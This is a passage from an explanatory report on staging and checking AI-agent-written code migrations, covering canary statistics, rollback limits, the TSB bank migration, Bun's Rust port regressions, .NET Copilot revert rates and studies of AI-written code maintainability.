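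The last column of the table is for a service that gets a million requests a day, sends 1% of them to the new version, and compares those with an equal number handled by the old version.

| Error rate in the new version (old: 0.10%) | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | about 1,100 | under 3 hours |
| 0.20% | about 23,500 | 2 to 3 days |
| 0.12% | about 431,000 | 43 days |
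| 0.11% | about 1.65 million | 165 days |

Comparing the canary with all the remaining 99% of traffic shortens the 43 days to about 24. Either way, a small canary can take weeks to reveal a slightly worse port, though it catches a badly broken one within hours. The shadow run needed 15,000 requests to find a fault of the same size, which is a good reason to do it first.

Rare faults may not appear in a canary at all. If a fault strikes once in a million requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in 431,000 requests is

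1 − (1 − 0.000001)^431,000 ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. A 95% chance would take three million requests, which is 300 days at 10,000 a day.

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that requests fail independently. A team normally assigns whole customers to a version, so that nobody's basket moves back and forth between versions, and one customer's requests can all fail for the same reason. If one customer's odd data causes 200 errors, the team has learned about only one fault. For the same reason, 431,000 requests from a few hundred customers give the team much less information than the same number from a hundred thousand customers.

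The count also leaves out failures that the system doesn't record. If the new checkout wrongly adds 4.90 euros for delivery, the order goes through and no error appears in any log. So the shop also has to watch business figures, such as the average delivery charge, refunds and complaints.

### Flags and rules for stopping

A feature flag lets a team move customers between versions without installing anything. In the shop, it could look like this:

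```python
def delivery_charge(order):
    if order.customer_id % 100 < rust_share:
        return new_delivery(order)
    return old_delivery(order)
```

With `rust_share` at 1, only customers whose number ends in 00 get the new version. At 10, they keep it and nine more endings join them. Setting it to 0 sends everybody back within seconds. (If customer numbers follow some pattern, the team should scramble them first, or the canary group won't be typical.)

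A flag can also switch back to the old code automatically. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, is moving parts of its Python code to Rust. According to LiteLLM's *Rust gateway*, users turn on the Rust path for one model at a time by adding `rust: true` to its settings, and Python takes over again on any error. Python also still handles logins, routing and spending records for now.

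Rerunning a request in Python when the Rust code crashes protects users from the crash, but not from wrong answers that look right. The team must also count these reruns, since Rust code that fails on every tenth request would otherwise seem to work perfectly. And if the Rust code in a checkout charged a card and then crashed, the rerun would charge it again.

The team should write down its rules for stopping before the release starts. Otherwise people who have worked on a port for months will explain away each bad number. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* recommends that preparation include settling a promotion policy, which sets the conditions under which new code may advance.

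A simple rule might stop the release if more than 20 of the first 10,000 canary requests fail. At the normal rate of 0.10%, the team expects 10 failures, and the rule would stop a good port fewer than 2 times in 1,000. If the true rate were 0.30%, it would stop the release about 96% of the time. At 0.12%, it would stop the release only about 1% of the time, so a second rule has to catch small rises over a longer period. Some events, such as a customer seeing another customer's order, should stop the release the first time they happen.

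If a team runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as the data come in and stops at the first alarm, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%. That may be acceptable for a safety check, because returning to the old version needlessly does far less harm than missing a fault. It is much worse to check repeatedly for a good result and widen the release when one appears.

### What a rollback does not repair

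Going back to the old version, a *rollback*, restores the old code but leaves everything the new code did in the meantime. With changed data formats, the team can prepare. If the new checkout stores totals in cents and the old one in euros, the new one can save both during the release:

```diff
-{"order": 81, "total": 50.00}
+{"order": 81, "total": 50.00, "total_cents": 5000}
```

The old version reads `total` and ignores the extra field, so it can take over again at any time. The team has to check beforehand that the old version ignores that field. The new version stops saving `total` only once nobody will need the old one. After that, a rollback would also require converting the data.

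The shop can't undo some actions, however well it prepares. Once it has told a customer that a parcel is on its way, charged a card or shipped the wrong mug, it can only apologise, refund the money or send another mug. It can make such cases rarer by holding the canary group's parcels for an hour, or by requiring a person to approve unusually large refunds.

Corrupted records are often the hardest kind of damage to repair because other records build on them. A wrong order total changes the customer's loyalty points, the monthly accounts and the tax return. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the wrong totals along with all of today's correct orders. Labeling every record with the version that wrote it makes the affected records easier to find. After three days of a 1% canary, the shop would have about 600 orders to check instead of 60,000.

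### TSB's single switch

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018, without using AI agents. The platform, built by a sister company, replaced systems belonging to TSB's former owner, Lloyds. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branches, telephone banking, the website and the app. The failures affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December 2018. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, announced that they had fined TSB £48.65 million for managing the migration and its supplier poorly.

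The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found in its 2019 report that the bank had chosen to move to the platform mostly in a single event and that the platform was not ready for the full customer base. Two data centres were supposed to share the work, but the performance tests had covered only one.

A small canary might have missed this too, since 1% of TSB's customers, or 52,000 people, would have put little strain on a platform meant for 5.2 million. Widening the release in steps would have raised the load while most customers were still on the old systems. It would also have been expensive and awkward, because customers on the two platforms would have been paying each other, both platforms would have needed correct balances, and TSB would have had to keep paying Lloyds. Still, it is hard to believe that this would have cost more than eight months of disruption.

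### How Bun's port reached its users

A bank or a web shop can switch its own servers back to the old version, but Bun is a program that people download, so its team can't undo a new version for those who have installed it. The team has to stage the release by offering different versions to different people.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who bore the risk | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 14 May | merge, then a canary build | developers who installed it | yes, with a special command |
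| 17 June | Claude Code 2.1.181 | users of Anthropic's coding tool | no, it came inside another product |
| by 8 July | Prisma Compute's public beta | users of the beta | they chose a beta |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4, the first stable Rust version | everybody who upgraded | yes, by upgrading |

When he merged the port, Sumner was ready to commit to it but "not yet confident enough to release it". Unlike the canary release described above, Bun's canary build is tested by volunteers, who aren't a random sample of users. For example, Prisma, which makes database tools, tried the port because the Zig version leaked memory and could not recover its connections after a pause. The Rust version handled both problems, but that is little evidence of how it would work for users who had no trouble with the Zig version.

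Claude Code's users were the first large group to run the port without having asked for it. Three weeks after the switch, Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." It was better for the company to put the port into its own product first than to start with other companies' products, though the people exposed were still its customers. But Claude Code is a single application, so however many people run it, they mostly use the same parts of Bun. A fault in Bun's development server for web pages, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

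The evidence from June also applied only to the code as it stood that month. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted 15,800 commits by Bun's automated account in a single month before the stable release. If a team changes the program that much between stages, the earlier stage tested a different program. The remedy is to repeat the canary with a fixed release candidate that agents may change only to repair faults.

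Writing the port took 11 days, but users waited 14 weeks after the merge for a stable version. Piirainen, a developer who had moved all of his own projects to Bun, lists a series of announced release dates that passed without a release, starting with 7 July, and quotes users who no longer believed them. The delay was probably good for people who needed a stable version. But if a team announces a date without giving the conditions for release, users can't judge whether a delay means the team is being careful or is in trouble.

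Bun 1.4 included many changes besides the port. Bun (2026) lists fixes for over 2,900 issues, many new features and a change in how the program manages memory. Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, which the release notes attribute mainly to changes in memory management. Breakages are also hard to trace to a cause. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's upgrade log, describes four places where existing projects stopped working, one of them because Bun now enforces the rules for a settings file more strictly. That change looks deliberate, but a user whose server won't start can't easily tell it from a translation error. Releasing the port alone first, with the old features and quirks, would have made both the gains and the faults easier to trace.

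Bun has kept fixing bugs in the new release line. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports 166 fixed issues on 10 October but doesn't separate old bugs from new ones. Version 1.4.5 was the latest on 26 November, according to The Stack Sentinel's *Bun vs Node.js benchmark* (2026).

Companies that build on Bun can add stages of their own. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, had been using Bun 1.3.3. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) announces that customers can choose version 1.4.4 for each project, and gives a retirement date for the old runtime. Customers know which version they are getting and can try it on an unimportant project first.

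### How Microsoft and GitHub switched live products

GitHub moved Copilot's users to the new runtime gradually. It shipped 135 releases during the port, so each contained, on average, about one of the 128 pieces of new Rust. A user who updated often was running a mixture of the two languages, and if something broke, the previous release was less than a day old and nearly identical. The drawback is that users are testing the new code throughout the port. GitHub announced the Rust runtime in August, and Toub described the project in detail on 17 September, so many users had probably been running parts of it before they heard about it.

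GitHub was more careful with the fastest way to use the runtime, which is to run it inside the same process as the program that calls it. It made this mode opt-in and kept the runtime in a separate process by default. The caution makes sense because a crash in a shared process stops both the runtime and the calling program, while a runtime that crashes in a separate process can be restarted by the calling program.

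Microsoft switched Copilot Cowork's runtime to Rust when customers were already paying for the product. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), dated 16 June, Microsoft promised that customers would pay only for what they used and that tasks would keep running when their laptops were off. The switch happened between that announcement and 2 November, when Brekelmans described it publicly. Any fault during that period could have affected customers' documents and messages.

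Agent products are harder to release in stages than web shops. Their tasks can run for hours, so the team must either let each task finish on the version that started it or convert half-finished work for the other version. Letting tasks finish is much safer, but the team must keep both versions running until the last task on the old version ends. It is also hard to do a shadow run, in which the new version is given the same tasks as the old one so that the team can compare their actions. The model behind the agent may take a different route each time, so two correct runtimes can produce different actions, and sending every task to the model twice doubles the bill. The team can avoid both problems by recording the model's replies during the old version's run and replaying them to the new version. Any remaining difference then comes from the runtime or from the data it read.

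### When to remove the old version

The team has reason to keep the old version after every customer has moved, because many faults will first appear then, when the release seems finished. If a service handles a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault will occur about once a day at full traffic, but only about once in 100 days in a canary release that receives 1% of requests.

Somebody also has to notice them. If the service handles N requests a day, a fault strikes a share p of them, and users report or the team detects a share d of those, the time needed for a 95% chance of hearing about it at least once is about

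T = 3 / (N · p · d)

With a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault and one report for every ten cases, T is 30 days. The online shop, with 20,000 orders a day, would have to wait 1,500 days, or over four years, which no shop will do. So a small service has to look for rare faults with generated inputs and accept that it will miss some.

The formula doesn't apply to faults in code that runs on a fixed schedule. The shop's code for closing its accounts runs once a month, and its tax return code runs once a year, however many orders come in. I would keep the old version ready through at least one month-end, and keep the old year-end code until the new code has produced a correct tax return, even if the rest of the old version has been deleted.

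Keeping the old version usable requires its source code, servers, a compiler that still works and data it can still read. The old version also goes out of date. Bun 1.4.4 included security fixes from October, and Sumner had declared 1.3.14 the last version in Zig, so a user who went back to 1.3.14 would have lost those fixes. For a service, the team would have to make each urgent repair in both versions. This work grows every week, while the chance of a new fault appearing falls.

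The team should practise the rollback while few customers are on the new version, because an untested rollback may not work. Before deleting the old code, the team can block all calls to it for a few weeks and log every attempt. Any logged call means something still depends on the old code, such as a nightly job nobody remembered to move, and the team can lift the block within minutes.

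## Defects found after migrations were merged

Sumner counted 19 known regressions in Bun's port eight weeks after merging it and six weeks before its stable release. The team had already fixed all of them. Sumner uses code to explain four.

### How four of Bun's regressions happened

An *assertion* in a program states something the programmer believes is always true, and stops the program if it turns out to be false. Bun's development server updates a web page while somebody edits its source files, and to do so it keeps a record of the files that have changed. The Zig code added a file to this record inside an assertion, and an agent translated that line almost word for word. In simplified form:

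```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected_position);
```

Here `insert_stale` adds the file and returns its position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program adds the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` works only in debug builds. In a release build the compiler drops the whole line, including the call that adds the file. Some projects that use React, a library for building web pages, then failed with an error after an edit. The usual way to avoid this is to do the work on one line and check it on the next:

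```rust
let position = graph.insert_stale(file);
debug_assert!(position == expected_position);
```

Another regression involved UTF-16, a text format that stores characters in two-byte units. If five bytes followed the marker at the start of a file, for example, the Zig code read two units and ignored the fifth byte. The Rust code used a library function that stops the whole process if a byte is left over. A server that read its users' text files this way could have crashed on a single damaged upload. The fix rounds the length down to an even number before converting.

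The forgotten placeholder in the code for long file names caused a third regression. Bun keeps these names in a main list and, when that is full, in overflow blocks. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in Zig, but only 64 with the placeholder:

- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Real projects reached the port's lower limit and triggered a bug inherited from the Zig code. That code could try to use one block more than the list had room for, but only after 8.4 million names. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux didn't check for this and would have overwritten other memory. Rust does check, so the port crashed, which is usually less harmful.

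The fourth regression misprinted a package name. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>` that control text colour. In Zig, the compiler converts these markers before the program runs, and the program inserts package names later. The Rust function looked for markers in the finished message, including the inserted names. One command prints package names as clickable links, which end in a backslash. The function dropped the backslash in front of an `<r>` and printed the `r` as text, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. The damage was trivial, but many security holes also arise when a program treats a user's text as part of its own template. The team replaced the function with a macro that handles the markers at compile time, as Zig did.

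### Why the tests missed them

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Python and JavaScript but behaves differently. For example, `round(2.5)` returns 2 in Python, while `Math.round(2.5)` returns 3 in JavaScript. A reviewing agent that only checks whether every old line has a counterpart will miss these regressions because the counterpart exists.

Tests would have caught these defects only under unusual conditions. To expose the faulty assertion, a test had to run a release build, load a React project with a particular kind of route and then change a file. Exposing the limit on names required a project far bigger than a test suite would normally include. The misprinted name would have shown up only in a test that compared the exact characters on the screen.

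The suite was also written for a Zig program. In Zig, code inside an assertion always runs in a release build, so there was no reason to test whether it did. A port can therefore introduce faults in places that were safe before, and a suite that worked well for the old program may have few tests there.

A team can prepare for these defects by listing the operations that look alike in the two languages but follow different rules. For Zig and Rust, the list would include assertions, type conversions, out-of-bounds indexing, and compile-time behavior. Agents can then search the whole port for each one. Finding every `debug_assert!` takes seconds, and a person or an agent then only has to check whether the code inside has side effects.

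### What the count of 19 leaves out

The 19 regressions amount to one for every 41,000 lines in a program of about 780,000 lines. The Rust version also fixes 128 older bugs, almost seven for each regression. That is encouraging, but the fixes don't cancel out the regressions. Some of the 128 bugs were crashes and memory leaks, but others were as minor as help text in the wrong colour, and correcting that doesn't help a user whose server crashes on a damaged file. Prisma, an outside party, also reported the improvement, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from Sumner.

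The 19 regressions are a minimum, because they exclude faults that nobody had encountered or reported. By July, the port had run mainly for volunteers and the users of two products. The team was also more likely to learn of crashes than of wrong answers, because Bun collects crash reports automatically. *Fix panic converting over-long Windows paths to UTF-16*, by Bun's automated account, robobun (2026), describes a repair prompted by one such report. The count also comes from the vendor, which decides what qualifies as a regression.

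A clean-up three weeks after the merge found far more than 19 things to repair. Agents had left markers in the code wherever something still needed finishing or checking, and 2,327 of them were still there. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) reports what happened to them. Many were out of date, but the clean-up produced about 495 code fixes or completed checks. Some of these filled plain gaps:

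- A function that should have opened a web address never started the program that opens it.
- Bun no longer fell back to its help text when the file to run was missing.
- Different Windows errors all came out as "Unexpected".

The pull request doesn't give the number of fixes a user would notice, but if one in 25 were noticeable, those fixes would outnumber the 19 published regressions. Another 101 markers stayed in the code, with written work orders, because the changes were too risky for a bulk edit. Some concerned which thread owns a piece of memory.

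The clean-up also exposed a fault that another fault had been hiding. One repair let part of the hot-reload code run for the first time, and it crashed when a program started a second server. CI caught this before the merge. An unfinished port can contain more such faults, which aren't included in any count until somebody repairs the code that keeps them from running.

### Old bugs in the new code

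The Windows crash that robobun repaired occurred when a very long file path overran its buffer by one position. The same bug had already affected the Zig version, so it was not a regression. A faithful port keeps such bugs, and the agents sometimes knew they were keeping them.

CSS, the language for styling web pages, allows the font setting `italic small-caps 16px serif`. Bun's Zig code tried to read `small-caps` only if it had already read such a value, so it never did. The agents copied this condition into Rust and marked it in a comment as a likely bug. During the June clean-up, an AI reviewer found the fault and suggested reversing the condition. It also found a counter that missed one part of the program using a shared resource, with a comment that the Rust mirrored a bug in the Zig. Bun can free the resource once the count reaches zero, even if that part still needs it.

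After such a port, somebody has to collect the comments and act on them, because running both versions on the same inputs can't reveal a bug they share.

In the week Bun's Rust rewrite was merged, the team patched 36 security issues that were reachable in practice, according to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of the project's commits. It is hard to tell whether these issues came from the old code, the new code or both.

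### Kelley's objection to the tests

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, disputes how much Bun's tests can show. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he points out that Sumner relied on the test suite to justify merging a million lines, yet complained of endless bugs in Zig code that had passed the same suite.

The 19 regressions confirm Kelley's point that the tests couldn't catch everything. But testing the port was easier than testing ordinary development, because the tests only had to reveal where the Rust version behaved differently from the Zig version, not find bugs that both share. Kelley's objection is strongest where the test suite has gaps. If no test checks that Bun frees its memory after an error, a leak there could go undetected in the Zig version, and so could a new one introduced in the Rust version.

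Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed, which is true only if neither the agents' reviews nor Sumner's reading of part of the code counts as review. In the post that Kelley is answering, Sumner writes that a change this large could not have shipped without regressions, and he did not claim that the tests were perfect.

The argument was mostly about fuzzing. Sumner had written that Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Sumner replied on Hacker News with links showing that Bun used a fuzzer. Commenters there worked out that the team had added it in November 2025, shortly before Anthropic bought Bun and contact with Kelley's foundation ended, so both accounts may be accurate. Kelley originally called the claim "an outright fabrication", according to quotations in the thread, but that phrase is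 no longer in the post. One commenter complained that Sumner had answered only this point. A fuzzer that looks for crashes wouldn't detect a package name with an extra letter, so its use is weak evidence about the port's regressions.

Kelley argues more generally that bugs disappear when a team spends time on them, whatever the language. This fits some of the 128 fixes. For example, Bun's team improved its leak detector and found that the Zig version leaked about 3 MB each time a program used Bun to bundle its code. After 2,000 builds in one process, the Zig version used 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version used 0.6 GB. Engineers could have looked for that leak at any time, but Sumner reports that an earlier attempt to fix it in Zig was never merged because the team was less confident in the change without Rust's automatic clean-up. So Rust seems to have helped, along with the time the team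 spent.

Like Sumner, Kelley has a stake in the outcome. Kelley leads the project that Bun left and writes with open hostility towards Sumner.

### Regressions in the stable release

Bun released version 1.4.1 two weeks after the first stable Rust version. It fixed 202 issues, at least 13 of which Bun (2026) labels as regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On Macs, some addresses that resolve only on a company's private network stopped working. A change to how Bun deletes folders affected Prisma's database client, and another fault broke a popular tool for starting test databases.

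The release notes don't identify which of the 13 came from the port. Bun released the port together with many other changes, so most of the 13 could have other causes. At least one probably does. Converting a list that contains itself to text caused an error in 1.4.0, but that operation is part of JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine Bun uses to run JavaScript, which the port didn't translate. Willison (2026) found it interesting that the release notes played down the rewrite, which gives users even less help working out what broke their programs.

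The team could sort most of these regressions by running each failing program on two builds, the Zig build from just before the merge and the Rust build from just after. If the program works on the Zig build but not on the Rust build, the port is the likely cause. If it works on both, a later change broke it.

Ordinary development also causes regressions. Bun 1.4.2 fixed two regressions introduced by 1.4.1. One stopped programs built with the web framework Elysia from loading, and the other kept memory in use for too long. Judging whether 1.4.0 was worse than a normal release would require counting the regressions in several Zig-based releases of Bun in the same way.

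### How often .NET's maintainers undid an agent's change

Microsoft has published figures for a much larger number of changes, covering all 878 pull requests that its Copilot agent opened in .NET's main repository between May 2025 and March 2026. Most were ordinary bug fixes, tests and features, not migrations. Maintainers chose every task and tended to give the agent well-defined ones, keeping work that needed more judgement for people. The closest thing to a migration was an update from version 16 to version 17 of Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, for which the agent wrote tools that regenerated the data files.

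Maintainers merged 535 of the requests, or 68% of those they had decided on, compared with 87% for Microsoft's engineers and 80% for outside contributors. A rejected request isn't always a failure. In one case, the agent changed the rules for text patterns as asked and had to alter existing tests to match. The reviewer saw from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed the request.

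Maintainers later reverted three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). At the higher rate, they would have reverted about four of the agent's changes, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. With only three reverts, the agent's long-run revert rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%.

A low revert rate is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks:

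- Fifty-nine percent of the requests dated from 2026, so their code had been in use for less than three months.
- Two thirds of the lines that the agent added were tests, which can't break a customer's program. In a sample of people's changes, the share was half.
- Microsoft searched for later requests with "revert" in the title, which misses faults that somebody repaired in a new change.

The revert rate is even less informative for a migration, because teams don't revert a million lines over one faulty assertion. Bun's team never reverted the port, so its revert rate is zero despite 19 known regressions. A more useful study would follow every merged change for the same length of time, say six months, and count later bug fixes to the same lines. It would also need to compare agents with people doing similar tasks.

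### Which check would have caught which defect

| Type of defect | Example from Bun | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside an assertion | changed files missing from the server's record | run the tests on release builds, and search for calls inside `debug_assert!` |
| Different rules for odd input | crash on a leftover byte | compare both versions on texts of every short length |
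| Unfinished code | limit of 270,272 names, web address that never opened | search for placeholders and open markers before merging |
| Old mistake that became reachable | one block too many in the list of names | lower the limit in a test build and fill the list |
| Steps in a different order | `oxfmtr` | compare screen output exactly, using names that contain markers and backslashes |
| False promise to the compiler | text freed while still in use, in `PathString::init` | run Miri |
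| Bug copied from the old program | `small-caps` not recognised | test against the CSS standard |
| Change that breaks other people's software | Prisma's database client | run popular packages' own tests on each release candidate |
| Fault that depends on the user's surroundings | addresses on private networks | a canary release to users with varied networks |

The right check is easy to name in hindsight, and a team can't run every conceivable check before a merge, but some take little effort. Going through 2,327 open markers at a minute each would take one person about 39 hours, and agents could first remove those that are clearly out of date. If Bun's team had done this before the merge, it would probably have found the placeholder.

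Checks on other people's software take more work because the tests that come with a program or a standard don't cover everything that packages rely on. Bun 1.4.0 passed 97% of the file tests written for Node.js, the older program it aims to replace, but still broke a database client because of how it handled deleting a folder.

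## Maintaining code that nobody on the team wrote

To repair a fault in a released port, somebody has to understand the code around it. Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that reading the code is not enough. He saw the main product of programming as the understanding programmers build up as they work, which he called the program's *theory*. Programmers who have the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with, why the code is the way it is, and where a new requirement belongs. He thought no documentation could hold all of this.

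In one of Naur's examples, a second group of programmers set out to extend a compiler. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and advice from the original programmers. Even so, they proposed several additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have ruined its simple structure. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it ineffective.

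Naur considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He advised a new team to discard a dead program's code and solve the problem from scratch, because fitting a theory to someone else's code is slow and frustrating. Spolsky later gave the opposite advice because he thought the old code itself held the knowledge.

Bun's team had worked on the Zig version, so after the port to Rust it still knew what Bun does and why. But the Rust code also contains decisions that are not in the Zig code, such as which part of the program owns each piece of memory. Agents proposed most of these decisions, and the contexts they worked in are gone. By contrast, if the programmers who wrote a tax system retired years ago, the program was already dead in Naur's sense, and porting it to a newer language doesn't change that.

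### How debt differs from a defect

Suppose an agent ports the online shop and writes the 50-euro rule for free delivery in three places: the basket, the checkout and the confirmation email. All three are correct, so every test passes and the new version behaves like the old one. Then the owner raises the limit to 60 euros, and a developer has to find and change all three. This extra work is *maintainability debt*, future work caused by code that runs correctly but is hard to understand or change. If the developer misses the email, the debt leads to a defect, and customers see the wrong delivery charge.

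A defect gives a wrong result on some input, so a test can in principle reveal it, but technical debt shows up only when somebody changes the program and the work takes longer or introduces new faults. Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, comparing the extra work on each later change to interest. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites an estimate that developers waste 23% of their time on technical debt. It also cites Storey's distinction between debt in the code, gaps in a team's shared understanding, and missing records of why the code is as it is. A port can have tidy code even when the team doesn't understand it well and lacks records of why it was written that way.

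### Keeping the old structure or designing a new one

Maintenance was one reason why Sumner had the agents follow the Zig so closely. As evidence that this worked, he shows the same function in both languages. It decides what to do when a file declares the same name twice. In shortened form, the Zig for one case is:

```zig
if (comptime is_typescript_enabled) {
    if (existing == .import) return .replace_with_new;
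}
```

The Rust is:

```rust
if IS_TYPESCRIPT_ENABLED {
    if existing == Kind::Import { return ReplaceWithNew; }
}
```

Somebody who knew the first version will recognise the second immediately. Even the comments are the same. Both include a comment that TypeScript "presumably" allows this because the import may only name a type, so the port has preserved somebody's guess, which may come from the Go code that Sumner ported by hand in 2021.

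This function is an easy case, though, because it only compares values and manages no memory. A Zig programmer who assumes that similar-looking Rust behaves the same way will misread lines such as the faulty `debug_assert!` and won't expect additions such as `Box::leak`, which the Zig code never needed.

Code from the old files can also be hard to find after a rewrite. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 113 Zig files without a matching Rust file as not yet ported, but much of that code has probably moved to files with other names, since the build no longer compiled any Zig and the tests passed.

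Sumner claims that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code, but this is the team's impression, and he reports no measurement of it. A test could have each of Bun's longtime engineers repair several planted faults by hand, half in the last Zig version and half in the first Rust version. Each fault would go to some engineers in Zig and to others in Rust, and some of the faults should involve memory. If the claim is right, the engineers should be about as fast in Rust as in Zig and introduce no more new faults in Rust than in Zig. Repeating the test with Rust programmers who have never seen Bun would show whether the port is also clear to newcomers.

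A redesign can use the new language as its programmers normally do and leave out workarounds that nobody needs any more. The people who design it also have to think the problem through, which by Naur's account is how a team gets its theory of the program. But if the old functions have no counterparts in the new version, testers can't compare intermediate results between the two versions and have a harder time telling a deliberate change from a mistake.

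A redesign can also add permanent work. Shopify built apps with React Native, which lets iPhone and Android apps share code, and later replaced them with separate versions in Swift and Kotlin. According to Engineer's Codex, the company accepted the work of maintaining two codebases to get better performance and avoid React Native upgrades.

A team can get some of the benefits of both literal translation and redesign by translating the code literally first, then redesigning one module at a time and checking each step against the literal port. Sumner plans to do this with Bun, but once a port works, nobody has a pressing reason to start the redesign.

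### Measurements of AI-written code

The most direct experiment on human maintainers is by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*. In late 2024 they collected 76 versions of a new feature for a small Java web application, 39 written with an AI assistant and 37 without. They then randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of these versions to extend without AI. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes for versions written with AI and 173 minutes for those written without it.

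The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the apparent advantage for AI may be due to chance. With so few participants, the experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. Many of the times are the participants' own estimates because about half of them took breaks. Nobody had given an agent the entire first task, so the result provides little evidence about code that no person worked through.

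One participant in the first stage had the AI add 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of the AI's lines were comments, tests and a large library. The code still got the second-highest score for quality, because the score averages over files and doesn't measure how much code there is to maintain.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. After adoption, complexity (roughly, the number of branches in the code) rose by 42% relative to the comparison projects, and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30%. Developers on the projects that adopted Cursor wrote three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months.

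Most of the added complexity came from having more code. In a second model that allowed for the size of the codebase, projects using Cursor were only 9% more complex and had no significant excess of warnings. That model also estimates how complexity affects later work. He and colleagues write that doubling it reduces the lines a project adds by 64.5%, but their coefficient of −0.718 gives a smaller loss:

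1 − 2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.39, or 39%

Two studies of duplication measured different things, so their findings can both be right. He and colleagues found no significant increase in duplicated lines. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents write more redundant code than people do, counting code that does the same job in different words, which a search for identical lines misses. The shop's three delivery rules could easily be of this kind. The same study found that reviewers were less negative about AI-written pull requests than about people's, so they are unlikely to be keeping the redundant code out.

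Studies disagree more about later repairs. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files. Bug fixes made up 12% of later changes to the agents' files and 17% of later changes to the people's files. These differences could mean the agents' code was good, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand.

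In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to find out why studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. One earlier study found that people's lines stay unchanged for longer than agents' lines. Another found no clear difference overall but more bug fixes in agents' code. Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or pull requests.

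Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, stayed unchanged longer than people's code in 24 of 44 analyses. There was no difference in 19, and people's code stayed unchanged longer in one. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, there was no difference in 40 of 44 analyses. About one change in four was a bug fix, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

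These studies follow features and fixes that agents added to code people already knew, not whole migrations. A developer who met a puzzling function could usually rely on familiar code around it, but after a port, all the surrounding code is new too. Long-term evidence is missing even for ordinary changes. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have agents redo old bug fixes and to compare how debt grows over successive releases, but only the design has been published so far.

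### Will agents maintain what agents wrote?

If agents do all the work of maintaining the code, people might not need to understand it. Bun already works partly this way. Its fuzzer sends any fault it finds in a parser to Claude, which reproduces the fault and proposes a repair for a person to review.

In the public projects that researchers have studied, people still did most of the maintenance on agents' code. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later changes to agents' files, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the changes to agents' code. However, both studies start from pull requests opened in 2025 or slightly earlier, and agents have improved a lot since then.

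Researchers have also tested whether agents do worse when they work on code written by agents. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions in real projects and had an agent write them again. In separate runs, an agent then had to resolve a real issue in the project, once starting from the rewritten functions and once from the originals. Both versions passed the same existing tests, so the rewrite was a little like a port, except that the agent doing it couldn't see the old code.

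In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer issues when they started from functions an agent had written, by up to 13 percentage points. Small differences in how functions checked their input and handled errors predicted this gap better than the usual measures of complexity, which mostly didn't explain it. For example, a rewritten function might return zero for an empty basket where the original reported an error.

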